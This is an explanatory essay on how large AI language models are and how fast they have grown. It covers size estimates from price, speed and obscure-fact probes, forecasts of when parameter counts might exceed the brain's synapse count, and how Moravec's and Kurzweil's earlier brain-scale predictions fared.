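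Distillation made small models better still. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to match a larger one, for example by training it on text the larger one generated. Erdil thought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably both distilled. If so, the companies had trained larger models than the ones they were selling, and the shrinkage was partly a change in which models they released.

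Two newer practices also favored smaller models. Some models had begun to write out long reasoning before answering. If a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for every token the user sees, it has to write much faster than people read, and smaller models run faster. Developers were also training on synthetic data, which is text generated by AI models. Good synthetic data can take a lot of computation to produce, so a developer can use more computation for training without making the model larger.

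Erdil didn't expect models to keep shrinking. The move from Kaplan's formula to Chinchilla's could happen only once, and demand was unlikely to jump again as sharply as it had after ChatGPT. There are also limits to what a very small model can do, however good its data. And as hardware improves and customers can afford more computation per answer, larger models tend to make better use of that computation.

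### Published sizes in 2025 and 2026

Open-weight models started growing again. Meta's Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters in July 2024. A year later Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, which has 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). DeepSeek V4 Pro raised the record to 1.6 trillion in the first half of 2026, and Kimi K3 raised it to 2.8 trillion in July. According to Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Kimi models had been the largest open models for nine of the previous twelve months.

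Alibaba's largest open-weight model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, came out in August 2026. It has 2.4 trillion parameters in total, of which 95 billion are active.

Total parameter counts have not grown since then. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and it has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as Kimi K3, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A few months without growth do not establish a trend, especially since K3.1 is an update to K3.

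The number of parameters a model uses on each token, called its active parameters, has not always grown with its total size. GPT-3 used all 175 billion of its parameters on every token. Kimi K3 divides most of its parameters into 896 blocks, called experts, and picks 16 of them for each token. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters. So Kimi K3 is 16 times as large as GPT-3 but does about 60% as much arithmetic per token. Llama 3.1 also used all its parameters on every token, so it has almost four times as many active parameters as Kimi K3.

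The total parameter count is better for comparison with the brain than the number of parameters used at a time, because a synapse count includes synapses that are silent at a given moment. But anyone extrapolating from totals should consider that developers have kept adding parameters partly by using a smaller share of them at a time, which makes a model with a large total much cheaper to build than it was in 2020.

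### What developers disclose about closed models

Customers can use a closed model but not download it, so its published size is only the developer's claim. Alibaba is unusually open about the sizes of its closed models. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max* reports that the model of that name, from September 2025, has over 1 trillion parameters. Singh (2026) reported in *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards* that the company launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 with the same total as its predecessor, 2.4 trillion parameters, but 25% fewer active ones, 71 billion. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, reportedly said that its Grok 4.20 has 500 billion parameters and that the company was training models of 6 trillion and 10 trillion.

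Most figures for the size of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are rumours. In August 2026, the Chinese outlet TMTPost repeated a rumour that GPT-6 would have 10 trillion parameters, and gave estimates of 3 to 5 trillion for GPT-5.6 and about 8 trillion for Anthropic's Mythos 5. The article, *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* (roughly, "10-trillion-parameter models are destined for a cage"), is a poor source for these figures because it lists Qwen3.8 at 3.5 trillion parameters, when the model card lists 2.4 trillion, and once attributes Mythos 5 to OpenAI.

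Databases can't fill this gap. Epoch AI tracks over 3,700 models, but for some of them it has little more than benchmark results to estimate from. Its confidence ratings also need careful reading. According to Our World in Data, each rating describes the most uncertain of three numbers (training computation, parameters and amount of data), so a model with an exact, published parameter count can still be rated "Speculative".

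### Estimating size from price and speed

Outsiders can get some idea of a model's size from how fast it runs. To generate a token, chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, and memory speed limits how often they can do that. Suppose a server reads 40 terabytes per second. A 400-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits takes up 0.4 terabytes, so the server can read through it at most 100 times a second, and a user gets at most about 100 tokens a second. With a model ten times as large, the limit would be ten. (Mixture-of-experts models read less for a single user, but a server handles many users at once, and between them they need most of the experts.)

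Price is also a clue to a model's size, since a larger model needs more chips. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was also faster, producing 100 to 150 tokens per second, while GPT-4 Turbo produced at most about 55. Erdil compared these figures with Epoch AI's model of serving costs, assuming that an Nvidia H200 chip costs $3 an hour. He concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, but warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced about 60 tokens per second and cost $15 per million output tokens, which suggested that it was larger than GPT-4o and led to the guess of 400 billion parameters.

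Kimi K3 shows how quickly such estimates go out of date. Moonshot AI launched it at $15 per million output tokens, and it runs at 62 tokens per second, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, had the same price and almost the same speed, but Kimi K3 has seven times as many parameters as Erdil's guess for Sonnet. The difference is partly technical, since Kimi K3 stores its weights at 4 bits and uses a small share of them per token, and Moonshot AI recommends running it on 64 or more chips at once. The two companies may also have very different profit margins. Price and speed are therefore useful mainly for comparing the sizes of models from the same company and period.

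### Estimating size from obscure facts

Another method estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it knows. A model can work out the answer to a sum, but it has to store a fact such as the year a minor university opened. Models store only a few bits per parameter, so a model that knows more obscure facts probably has more parameters.

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) turned this into a measurement with 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty. One of the easiest is to name the capital of Portugal. Some of the hardest require naming a little-known computer scientist's research field, along with a paper, colleague or institution. Li ran six models of increasing size and set each question's level mostly by the smallest model that could answer it.

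Li then tested 93 open-weight models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line:

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + constant

Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points of accuracy. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li measures its accuracy and uses the fitted line to infer its size. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the actual size. The method's weakness is that five extra percentage points of accuracy double the estimate, so the result depends heavily on how the answers are scored.

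The first version of the paper went wrong in this way. It estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters and circulated widely on Twitter. Two researchers, who introduce themselves as Benjamin and Lawrence, reran Li's code and reported two main problems in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*.

The more important problem was in the scoring. In that version, a wrong answer lost a point and "I don't know" scored zero. Small models guess a lot, so their scores on the hard levels should have been well below zero. According to the paper, these negative scores were kept, but the code raised them to zero. This made small models look better than they were and flattened the line. On the flattened line, a model that scores 15 points higher than another is estimated to be about ten times as large. Without the floor at zero, the estimate is only about 3.4 times as large.

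The other problem was bad questions, with Benjamin and Lawrence flagging 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong. One asks which country Cape Simpson is in and accepts only Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson. A quarter of the questions about researchers used names that two or more established researchers share.

Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence say they are still quite uncertain about the true size, and they present the new estimate as evidence that the method is very sensitive to choices like these. They did confirm that recall of obscure facts rises steadily with model size, and that it tracks total parameters better than active ones.

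Li thanks them in the revised paper and changes the method. Li no longer penalizes wrong answers, which removes the question of a floor, and has dropped 89 ambiguous questions. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. For Claude Fable 5 it is 3.5 trillion, with a range of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. These ranges are probably too narrow. Li had very few open models of a trillion parameters or more to calibrate with, and none larger than 1.6 trillion, so the estimates for the largest closed models extrapolate beyond the calibration data.

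Size estimates are also too low for models that often decline to answer, because the revised scoring counts "I don't know" as ignorance. Li's estimate falls from 1.6 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6 to 236 billion for the later Opus 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals and treats such estimates as lower bounds.

A few closed models allow a rough check:

- Li puts Qwen3-Max at 606 billion parameters, while Alibaba put it at over 1 trillion.
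- Li puts Grok 4.20 at 689 billion, against Musk's reported 500 billion.
- GPT-4 scored almost exactly the same as GPT-5.1, which Li puts at 634 billion. That is about a third of the 1.8 trillion usually reported for GPT-4.

These estimates are off by factors of roughly 1.4 to 3, about what Li's error range allows. The scores also offer a check on how much models shrank in 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o scored only 3.2 points below GPT-4, which on Li's line makes it about 1.6 times smaller, whereas Erdil estimated eight times. Both methods are imprecise enough that the true figure could be anywhere between the two. Leading models probably did shrink, since much smaller open models had overtaken GPT-4, but the tenfold figure is rough.

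For GPT-5.5, a few trillion parameters is the most reasonable guess, and 10 trillion is possible. Li's estimates stop before GPT-6.

### Growth rates by period

The table applies the same growth formula to each period. A factor below 1 means that models shrank.

| Period | Comparison | Basis for the later size | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2020 | GPT-1 (117 million) to GPT-3 (175 billion) | Published | 39× |
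| 2020 to March 2023 | GPT-3 to GPT-4 (1.8 trillion) | Widely reported | 2.3× |
| March 2023 to December 2024 | GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (400 billion) | Erdil's estimate | 0.4× |
| July 2025 to July 2026 | Kimi K2 (1 trillion) to Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | Published | 2.8× |
| March 2023 to April 2026 | GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 (4.7 trillion) | Li's revised estimate | 1.4× |
| March 2023 to July 2026 | GPT-4 to Kimi K3 | Published | 1.1× |

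The figure for GPT-5.5 could be anything from 0.9× to 2× a year, given Li's range. The 2.8× for Kimi is exact, but it partly measures how fast one Chinese company caught up with sizes OpenAI had reached years earlier. The largest published size has grown by only about 14% a year since GPT-4. None of the rows include the very large demonstration models of 2021 and 2022, which had more parameters than GPT-3 but were much less capable than one would expect from their size.

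Any single growth rate quoted for AI models therefore depends heavily on the period chosen. Over five years, model size would grow 172-fold at 2.8× a year, but only about 1.9-fold at 1.14× a year.

### How Erdil's forecasts have done

In one of two forecasts at the end of the 2024 article, Erdil gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Erdil thought these models would probably come out in the first half of 2025.

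Taken at face value, Li's estimates support this forecast. They put Gemini 2.5 Pro at 3.0 trillion parameters, Grok-3 at 2.1 trillion and GPT-5 at 2.0 trillion, all above GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion. Claude Opus 4.1, an update of Claude Opus 4, is lower, at 847 billion. If GPT-4's size is also estimated with Li's method, at around 630 billion, all four models are larger than GPT-4. But Li's range for each of the four models includes 1.8 trillion. And if Benjamin and Lawrence's estimate of 1.5 trillion for GPT-5.5 is close to correct, GPT-5 was probably smaller than GPT-4, because it scored lower than GPT-5.5 on Li's factual questions.

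The forecast is more likely right than wrong, but nobody outside the companies can confirm this. Its Brier score would be 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. The forecast also doesn't specify which models count. Kimi K2 came out in July 2025 with 1 trillion parameters, and including models like it could change whether the forecast was right about "most" models.

In his other forecast, Erdil gave a 60% chance that leading models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after the next generation arrived. Counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, that period ends in August 2028. If GPT-5 had about 2 trillion parameters, tenfold growth would mean a model with about 20 trillion. No known model is close to that, though GPT-6 would be halfway there if the rumour that it has 10 trillion parameters were true.

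Tenfold growth in three years is about 2.2× a year. Open-weight models grew faster than that in the year to July 2026 and have not grown since. Li estimates that OpenAI's models grew from 2.0 trillion parameters for GPT-5 to 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5 in about eight months, which would also be faster, but the error in each estimate is larger than the difference between the two.

Erdil expected slow growth mainly because of cost. Erdil estimated that 2024 hardware could already serve a 100-trillion-parameter model at 10 to 20 tokens per second, for about $3,000 per million output tokens. That would be nearly as expensive as hiring a person, and Erdil guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasons for longer. Prices have since fallen a lot. If price rose in proportion to size, a 100-trillion-parameter version of Kimi K3 would cost about $540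 per million tokens, less than a fifth of Erdil's figure. A 20-trillion-parameter model would cost about $107, less than twice what OpenAI charged for GPT-4 in 2024. On cost alone, 60% now looks a little high.

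## When would parameter counts overtake synapse counts?

If models grow at a steady rate, the date of the size crossing depends on three numbers: the brain's synapse count B, the largest model's parameter count M, and the factor g by which models grow each year. After T years the largest model has M × g^T parameters. Setting this equal to B and taking logarithms gives

T = ln(B/M) ÷ ln(g).

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the middle estimate for the human brain is 200 trillion synapses, about 71 times as many. If parameter counts grew 2.3× a year, the pace from GPT-3 to GPT-4, they would close that gap in ln(71) ÷ ln(2.3) = 5.1 years, in the second half of 2031. With no growth, they would never overtake synapse counts.

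The table shows how many years it would take to close three gaps between parameter and synapse counts. The smallest gap is between a model with 10 trillion parameters and the popular figure of 100 trillion synapses. ByteDance was training a model of up to that size in August 2026, according to Reuters' *ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports*. The other two gaps start from 1.5 trillion parameters, the lowest estimate for GPT-5.5.

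| Gap | 1.2× a year | 1.7× a year | 2.3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times (10 to 100 trillion) | 12.6 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 100 times (1.5 to 150 trillion) | 25.3 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| 667 times (1.5 to 1,000 trillion) | 35.7 | 12.3 | 7.8 |

If parameter counts grow 1.7× to 2.3× a year, they would reach synapse counts in about 3 to 12 years. At 1.2× a year, they would take about 13 to 36 years. Counting from December 2026, they would overtake synapse counts between 2029 and 2062.

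The date depends much more on the growth rate than on the exact counts. If outsiders have a model's size wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by 10 months if parameter counts grow 2.3× a year, and by 16 months if they grow 1.7×. A drop in growth from 1.7× to 1.2× a year nearly triples the wait.

B is proportional to the exchange rate between synapses and parameters, so raising that rate a thousandfold delays the crossover by ln(1,000) ÷ ln(g) years. That is 8 years at 2.3× annual growth, 13 at 1.7× and 38 at 1.2×. If parameter counts grow 1.7× a year from Kimi K3's, models reach the low estimate of the brain equivalent, 10 trillion parameters, around the end of 2028 and the high estimate, 10,000 trillion, around the end of 2041. If ByteDance finishes its model at the full 10 trillion parameters, that model will reach the low estimate on completion.

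### Where the growth rates come from

Under DeepMind's 2022 formula, model size grows with the square root of training computation. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the growth in training computation at 4 to 5 times a year since 2010. Epoch AI estimates about 5 times a year for leading language models since 2020. At that rate, model size would grow about 2.2 times a year, close to the fastest growth rate in the table.

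The middle column corresponds to growth in the world's stock of AI computing power, which tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Models would then grow 1.7× a year, the square root of 3. Models could grow 1.2× a year, as in the slowest column, if training budgets grew by only 10% a year. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so those budgets would buy 43% more computation annually.

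Since GPT-4, developers have mostly ignored the square-root rule. Training computation multiplied while the largest published model size grew by only 14% a year, because smaller models are cheaper to serve. Developers can also exceed the size the rule predicts by making models sparser, which adds parameters without adding much arithmetic. Anyone forecasting when parameter counts will overtake synapse counts has to guess which of these will affect model size more.

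### The cost of training 150 trillion parameters

A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. At 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model with 150 trillion parameters would need 3,000 trillion tokens of text, and training it would take

6 × (1.5 × 10¹⁴) × (3 × 10¹⁵) = 2.7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

A sparse model with the same total might use a thirtieth of its parameters at a time, or 5 trillion. Only those active parameters count towards the arithmetic, as in the rule of thumb that *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) applies. Sparse models do best with more text per active parameter. At 120 tokens each, this one would need 600 trillion tokens and

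6 × (5 × 10¹²) × (6 × 10¹⁴) = 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 runs the size of GPT-4's each month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the site could do almost 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a month.

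| | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 150 trillion | 150 trillion |
| Active parameters | 150 trillion | 5 trillion |
| Training tokens | 3,000 trillion | 600 trillion |
| Training computation | 2.7 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Multiple of Grok 4's training | 5,400 | 36 |
| Time at the Wisconsin site | 48 years | 4 months |

Nobody is going to train the dense model this decade. The sparse one is within reach of a single very large data center, even if 120 tokens per active parameter is too few and the right number is twice that. (Lee's figure assumes 16-bit arithmetic, and training at 8 bits would shorten both times.)

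Developers also have a reason besides cost to choose sparsity. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fitted a formula to training runs with different degrees of sparsity. At every training budget, sparser models should have more total parameters and fewer active ones, and they can reach lower error in predicting text. However, *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that sparsity helps models memorize, while performance on reasoning tasks peaks near 20 training tokens per parameter and worsens below that. The sparse model in the table has only four tokens for each of its 150 trillion parameters. If the pattern holds at that scale, it would memorize a great deal but do worse on reasoning tasks than a smaller model trained with the same computation.

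A developer who only wanted to set the record for parameter count could do so now. Training the same sparse model on 15 trillion tokens, as much text as Meta used for Llama 3, would take 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly less than was used to train Grok 4. The model would probably be poor for the money, but it would meet the definition of the size crossing.

### Chips, money and text

The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023, according to Epoch AI. The leading developers' computing power has grown faster because they have taken a larger share of the supply. OpenAI's rose about fourfold a year through 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips. In Epoch AI's illustration, if two companies started with 20% of the world's stock and quadrupled their holdings every year while the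 total tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the chip industry.

The industry can't keep up its own pace for long either. Spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and the biggest cloud companies have been raising theirs by about 70% a year. At that rate, the total would equal all of today's world output in under nine years. Cash is a more immediate limit. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the five largest spenders were on track in June 2026 to invest more than their operations bring in by the third quarter of the year. About a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 also came from lengthening training runs, which Epoch AI expects could stop helping after 2027.

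Because of these limits, the growth rates in the table's fast columns cannot last for long periods. Growth of 1.7× or more a year is plausible until the early 2030s. For the 12.3 years in the bottom row to be right, that growth would have to last until 2039, which would require either an AI-driven economic boom or much more sparsity.

Developers would run short of text before they ran short of chips. Vladimir Nesov, who writes online about AI hardware, assumes that they can find at most 200 trillion tokens of distinct, useful training data, about half of it text and the rest other media. The sparse model needs three times that much data, and the dense model needs 15 times as much. Developers can train on the same data more than once and generate some with other models, but each repetition adds less than new data would.

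### Nesov's forecast of 240 trillion parameters by 2028

In 2026 Nesov estimated that the largest models would grow from about 10 trillion parameters that year to 30 trillion in 2027 and 240 trillion in 2028. This estimate, which starts from computer memory, is the most detailed argument that parameter counts will overtake synapse counts early.

The chips in one rack, a closely wired cabinet, read the model from memory in parallel. When a model is spread over several racks, each token passes through them one after another, so every extra rack slows the model down. Nesov calculated that a model can occupy at most two of Nvidia's GB200 racks and still produce up to 80 tokens a second. Two racks can hold 27 trillion parameters if each parameter takes 4 bits and half the memory is left free for users' conversations. Nvidia's Rubin chips have much faster memory, which raises the limit to four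 racks. Rubin Ultra, the next version, was due to come in a larger rack called Kyber, with about 110 terabytes of memory. Half the memory of four Kyber racks is 220 terabytes, enough for about 440 trillion parameters.

Memory therefore allows a model well above brain size in 2028, and the limit becomes training. Nesov expects a leading company to have 10 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2027 and to use 3 of them for a three-month run, which comes to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. For a model that uses a thirtieth of its parameters at a time, Nesov assumes that 240 tokens per active parameter is best. The number of active parameters N then follows from

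6 × N × 240N = 2 × 10²⁸,

which gives N = 3.7 trillion and about 900 trillion tokens. That is 4.5 times as much data as Nesov thinks exists. He splits the shortfall evenly, so that the model goes through the data 2.1 times and has 2.1 times as many active parameters, or 7.9 trillion. Multiplying by 30 gives about 240 trillion in total.

Growth from 10 to 240 trillion parameters in two years is 4.9× a year, twice the fastest rate in the table. More training computation explains only about a fourfold increase. The rest comes from the switch to a sparser design and from a shortage of data, which under Nesov's rule developers offset by making the model larger. Neither implies a proportionally better model. Nesov estimates that effective compute (training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) grows perhaps 20-fold, and says that total parameters shouldn't directly matter for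 capabilities. His forecast slows to about 1.8× a year after 2028 and reaches 1,400 trillion parameters in 2031.

The forecast also depends on Nvidia's Kyber rack, which may be delayed until 2028. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, reported a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a circuit board inside Kyber is too hard to manufacture. Nvidia has also dropped its fallback, which joined two existing racks, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*. Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, reported that Nvidia denied the delay. Nesov allows about a year between a rack's release and its wide installation, so a 2028 release would make 2029 the first year for models of this size. Until then, four ordinary Rubin racks could hold 83 trillion parameters, fewer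 than even the popular figure for the brain's synapses. A company could accept slower output or use Google's chips instead, so the delay would probably set the forecast back by about a year.

A bigger doubt is that developers may not build the largest model the hardware allows. Nesov calculates the size that makes the best use of the chips, and companies have often had reasons to stay below it. His figure for 2027 is 30 trillion parameters. If nobody has a model near that size by the end of that year, one with 240 trillion in 2028 is very unlikely.

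### Would anyone pay to use it?

Erdil estimated in 2024 that a 100-trillion-parameter model would cost $3,000 per million output tokens and generate 10 to 20 tokens per second. An hour of continuous output would then cost $108 to $216, as much as many professionals charge. Erdil expected most customers to prefer smaller models that reason for longer, though he called this speculation.

A small version of the test soon took place in the market. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) describes a very large OpenAI model, evidently GPT-4.5, that launched at 15 times GPT-4o's price per token. Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and an Epoch AI analyst believed that OpenAI itself thought it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-5 then used less computation than GPT-4.5 in pretraining,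 the main stage of training on text.

AI models kept getting more capable anyway. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. The blogger Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 from almost three years earlier, so most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training and from longer reasoning. This is what one would expect from Erdil's argument.

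Since then, text prediction has improved sharply and large models have become much cheaper to run. OpenAI's figures don't show how much of the improvement in prediction since GPT-5.3 came from larger models. Nesov suggests a price of about $165 per million output tokens for his 2028 model, which would have 240 trillion parameters. He starts from the $50 that Anthropic charges for Mythos 5, which he takes to have 1.3 trillion active parameters. The 2028 model would have six times as many active parameters, but arithmetic on Rubin chips should cost a little over half as much, so the price would be 3.3 times as high. At 60 tokens per second, an hour of output would cost about $36.

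At that price, cost alone would not rule the model out, but Erdil's comparison still applies. Kimi K3 launched at $15 per million output tokens, so the same money would buy 11 times as much output from it. A brain-sized model would sell only for tasks where it gives a better answer than a smaller model using 11 times as many tokens to think, check and try again. That may be true of the hardest problems in research or engineering, but it almost certainly isn't true of most everyday uses.

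### The size crossing in 5, 20 and 100 years

To reach 200 trillion parameters by December 2031, the largest model would have to grow 1.8× a year from 10 trillion, or 2.3× a year from Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. The outcome depends mostly on the true size of today's secret models and on how sparse developers are willing to make future ones. Enough computation should be available, since record training runs would reach the amount the sparse model needs in 2029 even if they grow only 2.5× a year from Grok 4. Demand is much less certain. There seems to be about an even chance that a model with 200 trillion parameters will have been trained by December 2031, and a lower chance that outsiders could confirm its size.

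Over 20 years, cost matters little. If no developer ever spent more on a training run than xAI spent on Grok 4, and chips kept getting 30% more cost-effective each year, that budget would cover the sparse 150-trillion-parameter model in about 2039 and the dense one in about 2058. Parameter counts are therefore likely to overtake synapse counts by 2046 if chips keep improving and developers still see some benefit in larger models. This could fail to happen if a better kind of model needs fewer parameters, or if companies and governments agree to hold AI back.

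Extrapolation can help answer whether parameter counts will overtake synapse counts by 2046, but it is almost no help in predicting how large models will be. Starting from Kimi K3, 20 years of growth at 1.2× a year would give about 107 trillion parameters, while 2.3× a year would give 48 million trillion. Under the square-root rule, reaching the larger figure would require 300 trillion times as much training computation. Past growth stops being a guide to future growth somewhere in the 2030s, when spending can no longer multiply.

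Over 100 years, the formula predicts that parameter counts will overtake synapse counts for almost any input. Growth of 4.4% a year from Kimi K3's parameter count would pass 200 trillion by 2126, so only near-complete stagnation would prevent it. The answer then depends on whether people are still building AI and whether it still consists of trained models with countable parameters. An engineer in 1926 could have plotted the number of valves in the largest electronic machines and extended the line to 2026, but transistors replaced valves within a few decades.

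## What became of earlier forecasts of brain-scale machines?

People have set dates for brain-scale machines since the 1970s, and many of those dates have passed. The most accurate forecasts were about processing speed. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that home computers would match the brain's speed before 2030, and they reached his estimate of that speed in about 2025. Forecasts of model size have been much less accurate. In 2017 and 2021, people expected models with 100 trillion parameters within a few years. Kimi K3, the largest leading model of known size, has 2.8 trillion.

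### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec's first dates were far too early. In the 1970s, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he estimated that computers were a million times less powerful than the brain and thought that electronics could close the gap in ten years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) explains that he had imagined an Apollo-scale effort costing a few billion dollars, which nobody funded. Computers in AI laboratories stayed at about a million instructions per second until around 1990 because, as prices fell, the laboratories bought cheaper machines rather than faster ones.

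By the mid-1980s Moravec had a better way to estimate the target. The retina, at the back of the eye, is nervous tissue whose job engineers can partly reproduce in software. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reckons that it detects edges and movement at a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

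100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is the weak step. By Moravec's own counts, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons would give an estimate 100 times lower. He found support in Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with about a thirtieth of the computing power Moravec estimated for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured that share, so the match is weak evidence for the estimate.

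Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* used a lower figure, 10¹³, and predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach it before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. That implies a 10,000-fold fall in price over 20 years, or about 1.6× as much computing per dollar each year. Both milestones came early. In 2004 Virginia Tech passed 10¹³ with 1,100 linked Macintoshes that cost about $6 million, and a $700 graphics card passed it in 2017.

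The 1998 forecast of 10¹⁴ operations per second in a home computer has also held up. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, launched in January 2025 at $1,999 (about $1,000 in 1998 money), runs at roughly that speed. It does so only on work that splits into many similar calculations, such as running neural networks.

Moravec's forecast of brain-scale machines in the 2020s left room for a slowdown. In 1998 a typical AI program could use about 500 million instructions per second, and matching the brain would take 200,000 times as many, or 17.6 doublings. The date would have been 2016 at the late-1990s pace of one doubling a year, and 2024 at the 1980s pace of one every 18 months.

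Moravec was wrong about memory, however. He allowed one byte per synapse, or 100 terabytes for the brain, and expected memory to keep growing in step with speed, as it always had. A home computer now has the speed he estimated for the brain, but the RTX 5090 has only 32 gigabytes of memory, about 1/3,000 of his estimate.

Moravec's predicted dates for machine ability are harder to score, because readers of *Mind Children* still disagree about whether "human equivalence" in 40 years meant intelligent machines or just the computing power for them. He was clearer in *Rise of the Robots*, where he predicted that robots with computers of this speed would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, about 20 years after the hardware became cheap.

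### Kurzweil's 200-times-faster brain

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil extended the same trend in computer prices towards a target 200 times Moravec's. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gave 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

Kurzweil's figure of 200 is doubtful. Carlsmith, writing for Open Philanthropy, assumed that an average neuron fires at most once a second, so the figure makes sense only if reproducing each signal takes hundreds of operations. Kurzweil's total still falls within Carlsmith's range. It is 20 times the 10¹⁵ FLOP per second that Carlsmith thought more likely than not to be enough.

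Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicted that a $4,000 computer would reach brain speed in 2019. It predicted that a $1,000 computer would do so between 2020 and 2025, according to *'Human' machines*, a review in The Christian Science Monitor. The later essay narrowed the forecast for a $1,000 computer to about 2023 and predicted that supercomputers would reach brain speed by 2010.

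Supercomputers reached the forecast speed only slightly late. The fastest one at the end of 2010 had about an eighth of the required 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, and the record passed that figure in 2013. China's LineShine, which TOP500 (2026) ranked first in June 2026, does 2.2 × 10¹⁸, or 110 times Kurzweil's figure for the brain. It kept first place in TOP500's November list. But LineShine reaches that speed on a benchmark that suits such machines. On HPCG, which makes processors spend more time waiting for data, it does 2.2 × 10¹⁶, about equal to Kurzweil's figure.

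Cheap computers fell much further short of the forecasts. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a critical blog post, compared the $4,000 forecast with an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and did 11 trillion operations per second, 1,800 times too few. This comparison is a bit unfair, because graphics cards offered far better value. Four top gaming cards cost under $5,000 in 2019 and together did about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16 bits, 50 times too few. The 2023 forecast missed by a similar margin, since Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,599 card from late 2022, was 60 times too slow.

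Computing prices fell more slowly than Kurzweil expected. He believed the growth rate was increasing, and his formula has computing per dollar rising 1.8× a year in 2000 and 2.1× a year by 2023. He also assumed the use of special neural-network circuits at least 100 times cheaper to run than ordinary ones. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, a 60-fold gap takes almost 16 years to close, so $1,000 would buy brain-scale computing in the late 2030s.

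Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, relied on even more growth. As AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, when the world would be spending at least $1 trillion a year on computing. By the mid-2040s, each year's new computers would have a billion times the power of all human brains combined. Kurzweil therefore put the singularity, a profound and disruptive transformation of human capability, in 2045.

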